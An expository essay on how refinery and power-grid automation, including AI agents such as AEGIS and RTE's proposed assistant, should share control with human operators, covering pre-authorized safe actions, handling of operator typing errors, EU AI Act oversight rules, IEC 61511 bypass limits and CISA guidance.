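The plant's official procedure required the operator to enter an abnormally low setpoint. When the riser is at 945 degrees, a setpoint of 945 gives zero error, so the loop stops adding catalyst. If the operator enters 930 instead, the loop registers the riser as 15 degrees too hot and starts closing the valve. The operator therefore has to predict how both the plant and the controller will respond to a setpoint that is not the correct target temperature.

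Krebsbach and Musliner call the false setpoint the only option available, but their list of operator actions includes setting an output by hand, which would also hold the valve still. Operators may have good reason to prefer the false setpoint, because if they set the output by hand, they would have to watch the valve during the upset.

A reasoning agent or the next shift could also mistake the false setpoint of 930 degrees for the real target. If nobody restores the old value when the air returns, the loop will keep the riser too cold.

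The obvious remedy is to record the assumption alongside the loop. If the air flow drops below a set fraction of normal, the software can hold the valve and tell the operator why. This takes very little code for one loop, but a refinery has thousands, and someone has to work out the assumptions behind each one. Engineers could start with the loops that appear in existing abnormal-situation procedures, since a procedure that calls for a false setpoint reveals a bad assumption.

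### Approval against time

If an agent waits for permission, its plan may be out of date by the time permission arrives. In their 1998 paper on AEGIS, Krebsbach and Musliner mention several procedures for replacing lost combustion air. One applies if a secondary pump is available, another if the loss is below a threshold, and others if nobody knows the cause yet.

Suppose the agent detects a 20 percent loss at 10:00 and asks to start the procedure for small losses. By 10:04 the loss has reached 50 percent, and the operator, who is working through a list of prompts, approves the request. The plan was right when the agent proposed it, and the operator may have been right to trust it, but it is wrong for a 50 percent loss.

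The agent should check a plan's conditions again when it receives approval, and withdraw the plan if they no longer hold. In a fast upset, though, the operator might approve one plan after another and see each one withdrawn. Operators could avoid this by approving a range instead of a single value, for example "cut the feed to no lower than 20,000 barrels a day", but they would then be accepting some moves they hadn't seen.

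Engineers can also separate actions that gain time from actions that need a diagnosis. Krebsbach and Musliner describe "compensatory" actions, which move the plant towards a safe state whether or not anyone has found the cause of the problem. Examples are reducing the feed, diverting it to temporary tanks, lowering temperatures and adding steam. These actions usually reduce profit temporarily, but by much less than a total shutdown would.

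These actions are good candidates for pre-authorization, which lets AEGIS act without asking. The agent could cut the feed immediately and then ask the operator how to restore the air. The plant would lose some production each time the agent misread a sensor. Some upsets also need a quick diagnosis, or part of the plant will shut down automatically.

Sometimes the agent has to wait for information. AEGIS needed operators to check off the tasks they had done by hand, but Krebsbach and Musliner report in a 2005 retrospective that operators strongly resisted this and couldn't be relied on to do it. AEGIS often couldn't rely on sensors instead. After someone closes a valve by hand, the temperature change may take 20 minutes to appear, which is too long to delay the next step. More sensors would help, but replacing sensors was already the largest part of plant maintenance costs, and refineries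 had often removed them for that reason.

### The operator's own mistakes

A control system that always obeys the operator will also carry out mistaken commands, such as the "99" an operator typed instead of "9" for a valve that was 5 percent open. The system could ask for confirmation, move the valve slowly or refuse the command. The table shows how each choice would affect a mistaken command and a deliberate one, assuming "slowly" means 10 percentage points a minute.

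| Response to "99" | If the operator meant 9 | If the operator meant 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The valve moves at once and upsets the unit | The valve opens without delay |
| Ask first | The valve doesn't move until the operator answers | The operator has to confirm |
| Move slowly | After six seconds, the valve is only at 6 percent | Opening takes more than nine minutes |
| Refuse | The valve doesn't move | The operator can't open the valve this way |

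Asking seems the best default, provided questions are rare. A threshold of 20 points would catch the jump from 5 to 99 without questioning most ordinary changes. It wouldn't catch a "6" typed instead of a "9", but that mistake would do much less harm.

Moving a valve slowly works if nobody ever needs to open it fast. Refusing a command makes sense only if the command would be wrong in every state of the plant, and engineers can rarely be sure of that. In an emergency, an operator may have a good reason to give a command that would normally be absurd.

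These responses don't help much with deliberate shortcuts, like that of the operator who closed a valve in two large steps instead of many small ones. Krebsbach and Musliner suggest that the operator found it annoying to watch the clock and make dozens of entries, and that the procedure gave no reason for doing so. The automation could make the entries instead. The operator would set the final position and the time allowed, and could stop the movement at any point. A short note on why the valve has to close slowly would also help, because an operator who doesn't know the reason may not connect a disturbance hours later with the shortcut.

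An agent that blocks departures from procedure needs good procedures to enforce. Musliner and Krebsbach wrote in 1999 that refineries check and update their written procedures regularly, but their later papers are more critical. According to the 2005 paper, several plants had binders of procedures untouched for years, and some trainers treated procedures as rough guidelines while others insisted on following them exactly. One 12-hour procedure consisted of a few general steps, each of which was complicated in practice. An agent enforcing such a document would sometimes block the better method.

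### A partner with a model of the plant

To resolve these conflicts, Krebsbach and Musliner propose an autonomous system that has a detailed model of the plant and acts as a full partner to the operators. They argue in their 2003 paper that better displays won't solve the underlying problem.

AEGIS had the beginnings of this in its Plant Reference Model, a shared store of information on the plant's layout, the purpose of each component, the current state and the suspected faults, with a confidence level for each fault. In the lost-air case, the model would record that full air flow is a goal and that the temperature loop depends on it, so the software could infer that the loop was no longer reliable.

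Krebsbach and Musliner themselves raise the main objection, which is that existing refinery models stop being accurate once something breaks. A partner that depends on a detailed model would then be least reliable in the situations it was built for.

The objection is weaker if a "model" can be something as simple as a record that a loop depends on air flow, which requires no simulation. Krebsbach and Musliner also propose "mini-models", small calculations inside a procedure that involve only a few factors. Their expert procedure for lost air calculates how much oxygen the unit has lost, replaces what it can with pure oxygen, and cuts the feeds to match what is left.

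For example, suppose the unit loses half its air. Air is about 21 percent oxygen, so for every 100 units of air it used to receive, it now gets 50, with 10.5 units of oxygen in them. If the procedure's limit of 30 percent enrichment means that oxygen may make up 30 percent of the gas, the amount $x$ of pure oxygen to add is given by

$$\frac{10.5 + x}{50 + x} = 0.30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 6.4$$

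The unit then has 16.9 units of oxygen, or about 81 percent of the normal 21, so it has to burn about 19 percent less carbon. The written procedure for novices would eliminate two of the feeds. Following the calculation keeps more production, and an operator can check it on paper.

A mini-model can't predict everything that follows from a 99 percent valve opening, so a partner would still need bigger models to question some commands properly. Building even a basic partner is slow. Cochran, Miller and Bullemer describe AEGIS in *Abnormal Situation Management* as a three-and-a-half-year program. AI specialists had written the procedures for the field tests, and plant staff worried about who would maintain them afterwards.

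AEGIS also conflicted with the way refineries document their work, because it had no complete plan to print for trainees or to show the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose process-safety rule requires written operating procedures. As a compromise, Krebsbach and Musliner propose writing out the most likely course of the whole response, noting the assumptions behind it, and revising only the affected steps when an assumption fails.

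### Operators as the designer's representatives

In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, propose giving the model to the operator. They treat plant control as teamwork between the plant's designers, automation and operators. Designers can't foresee every disturbance, so they need a competent representative on site. When something goes wrong, the operator in effect finishes the design to deal with it.

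Rasmussen and Goodstein object to planning more and more responses in advance. After the accident at Three Mile Island, for instance, some designers favored procedures that lead operators from symptoms to a response by fixed rules. Rasmussen and Goodstein think such aids risk giving trivial answers in common situations and wrong answers in rare ones, and so losing operators' confidence.

They want the computer to analyze live measurements and present the results neutrally, without recommending an action. It would check sensors against each other and against the balances of mass and energy, then compare the actual state with the intended one at several levels. The higher levels explain why something is needed and the lower levels show how to provide it. For the cracking unit, these levels might be:

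- purpose: keep the unit safe and, if possible, producing;
- function: supply enough oxygen for the carbon that has to burn;
- equipment: the blower, the oxygen supply, the feed valves and the slide valve.

An operator who looks only at the equipment sees a falling temperature and an opening valve. A display at the level of function would show that the unit has half the oxygen it needs, which makes it much clearer why more catalyst won't help. In an emergency, Rasmussen and Goodstein would have operators start at the top level by deciding whether to put the plant in a safer state, then look for other equipment that could do the job, and search for the root cause last.

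Operators also need the reasons behind a design, which manuals seldom include. An operator deciding whether to override an interlock has to know what it protects against. Rasmussen and Goodstein say that suppliers often struggle to explain these reasons because the engineer who knew them has moved on, so someone has to find the minutes of old project meetings.

They do accept automatic action where people would be too slow or the consequences too serious. The designer is then supposed to handle protection while the operator handles production. But designers don't fully trust their own protection, so they tell operators to watch it and intervene if it fails. The operator must then again judge a system without any written explanation of why it acts as it does.

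The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. Its reservations about expert systems concern the technology of the 1980s, but its point about unforeseen events still applies to any response that someone has to plan in advance. The approach also adds to the operator's work, as Rasmussen and Goodstein acknowledge, because the operator has to find the right display or ask the right question.

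### An assistant for grid operators

Power grid operators face a similar problem, with more warning but many more options. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier et al., 2020) comes from RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid. RTE's operators can reroute power by switching lines, change production, use batteries or limit consumption by a few percent. They mostly search for solutions by hand, test them in a simulator and work across dozens of screens.

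Marot and colleagues reject a fully autonomous grid because they think that only people can reasonably provide the necessary coordination and accountability. They propose an assistant that would replace streams of alarms with a list of tasks. Each task would show the problem, its priority, the time left, the possible actions and their expected effects. Operators could create, edit and reorder tasks, and would remain responsible for the decisions.

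One of their examples starts at 7:00, with forecasts of two possible incidents:

- In area 1, an incident at about 9:00 could overload some lines. Three corrective actions are available.
- In area 2, an incident at about 8:30 has only one remedy, which the operator has to apply in advance. There are only a couple of minutes to decide.

Waiting helps in area 1, because a simulation at 8:00 may show that the problem has disappeared. In area 2, waiting removes the only remedy, but using that remedy might weaken area 1. Marot and colleagues offer no solution, because they want to show how hard even a simple case is.

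An assistant can make such a decision easier by showing the deadline and comparing the likely results. It could also report afterwards what the action did to the grid, which operators seldom find out. But if the assistant leaves every decision to the operator, the remedy will lapse when the operator is busy with area 1 and misses the deadline in area 2.

Marot and colleagues' paper proposes a design but reports no operator trial. They recommend that the assistant start with routine, time-consuming tasks to build trust before it takes on harder ones. This is a sensible way to introduce an assistant, though success with routine tasks would be weak evidence of how it performs in an emergency.

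### Comparing the designs on the refinery cases

Nobody has tested these three designs against each other. The table shows how each would probably handle the refinery conflicts, judging from its description.

| Conflict | Partner (Krebsbach and Musliner) | Decision support (Rasmussen and Goodstein) | Assistant (Marot and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced control switches off in an upset | Shares the work step by step, so the operator doesn't inherit all of it | Shows the unit's state and limits, but the operator takes over everything | May give earlier warning, but the operator takes over everything |
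| The temperature loop doesn't know about the lost air | Recognizes that the loop's assumption has failed and can act | Shows the lack of oxygen, but the operator still has to stop the loop | Can recommend a way to stop the loop, which the operator carries out |
| A plan goes out of date while it awaits approval | Can take pre-authorized steps and replan | Leaves the fastest cases to automatic protection and the rest to the operator | Shows the time left, but may let the chance pass |
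| The operator types 99 instead of 9 | Can question the command if its model predicts trouble | Helps the operator see and correct the effects | Can warn of the consequences |

The partner does best in this comparison, largely because it can act. It also depends on the most knowledge being correct. If its model wrongly records that the air has failed, it could interfere with a loop that was working properly, whereas with a wrong display the operator would at least have a chance to notice the error.

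The designs are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Krebsbach and Musliner let the operator take over any step, and Rasmussen and Goodstein expect real systems to combine automatic action, advice and live analysis. The main disagreement is about decisions that a person has a few minutes to make, especially what should happen if that person doesn't answer. A reasonable rule, suggested by the compensatory actions, is that the agent may move the plant towards safety without an answer but must wait for one before doing anything that reduces safety to increase production.

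A list of the assumptions behind each control loop would be useful under all three designs. The partner could reason from it, the support system could display it, and the assistant could base its warnings on it. The list is also much cheaper than a full plant model, so it seems the best place for a refinery to start.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, makes some of these design choices a legal matter. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

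- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve every action. An agent with pre-authorized steps could comply if operators could understand and stop it. Separately, Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

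Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A grid agent that protects lines from overload could fall under this entry, while software that only plans maintenance probably wouldn't. The entry doesn't mention oil refining, but a refinery agent could still count as high-risk if, for example, it is a safety component of pressure equipment that an outside body must certify.

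The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. As of October 2026, Article 14 therefore does not yet bind grid operators or their suppliers.

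The requirement for a safe halt is the hardest to apply to a plant, because the process can remain dangerous after the software has stopped safely. An agent that halts halfway through the response to a loss of air may leave the oxygen flowing and the feeds uncut. Even a planned shutdown can be dangerous, as the 2018 explosion in Superior showed. A useful stop function would have to finish or clean up the current step, or show the operator exactly what remains to be done.

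### Rules on bypassing protection

An operator's power to override the safety instrumented system is limited. IEC 61511, the main international standard for these systems in the process industries, allows bypasses because technicians need them for testing and repair, but sets conditions. A plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough in the meantime. Someone has to authorize the bypass, the operator has to be able to see it, and the plant has to log it. Keys or passwords guard against unauthorized use.

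A person can trigger a plant's protection at once, but has to justify reducing it. Unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise, the standard calls for a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency button, that doesn't depend on the safety system's own logic.

The same asymmetry would suit a reasoning agent. It could have permission to request a shutdown but no ability to bypass an interlock, however good its reasons looked. The drawback is that a faulty agent could cause needless shutdowns, which carry their own risks. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe mistaken overruling of automatic safety actions as a major difficulty for safety assessments. Their complaint about missing reasons applies here too, because the person authorizing a bypass can judge it properly only if someone has recorded what the interlock is for.

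### Guidance on AI in operational technology

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Following the advice is voluntary.

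CISA and its partners advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before the operator notices it. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

Several of their recommendations bear directly on override:

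- Contracts with vendors should specify when an AI feature can be disabled, and give the operator control over it.
- Plants should set performance and safety thresholds below which they return to systems without AI.
- Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails.
- Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines.
- Staff should practice checking the AI against other evidence, such as temperature readings, vibration or their own senses.

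The separate identity in the logs would let an agent tell which changes the operator made. The practice should help operators keep manual skills that they may lose if they rely heavily on automation.

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) make a similar case for control by degrees in an older design guide, *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, written for the US research organization MITRE. They argue that because people are ultimately accountable for a system's performance, they must be able to stop a process, redirect it, switch between levels of autonomy or take manual control. Switching levels directly addresses the problem of all-or-nothing control. This guide isn't binding either, and McDermott and colleagues say that developers rarely use the published research it draws on.

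Keeping a person in the loop doesn't determine how long an agent should wait for that person. CISA's advice to fall back on conventional automation or manual control also needs care in a refinery. When the combustion air fails, the conventional automation is the temperature loop, which adds more catalyst, and manual control may mean taking over a unit two minutes from its limit. A plant that follows the advice should test its fallback in each important abnormal situation, including those where the fallback relies on the equipment that has failed.
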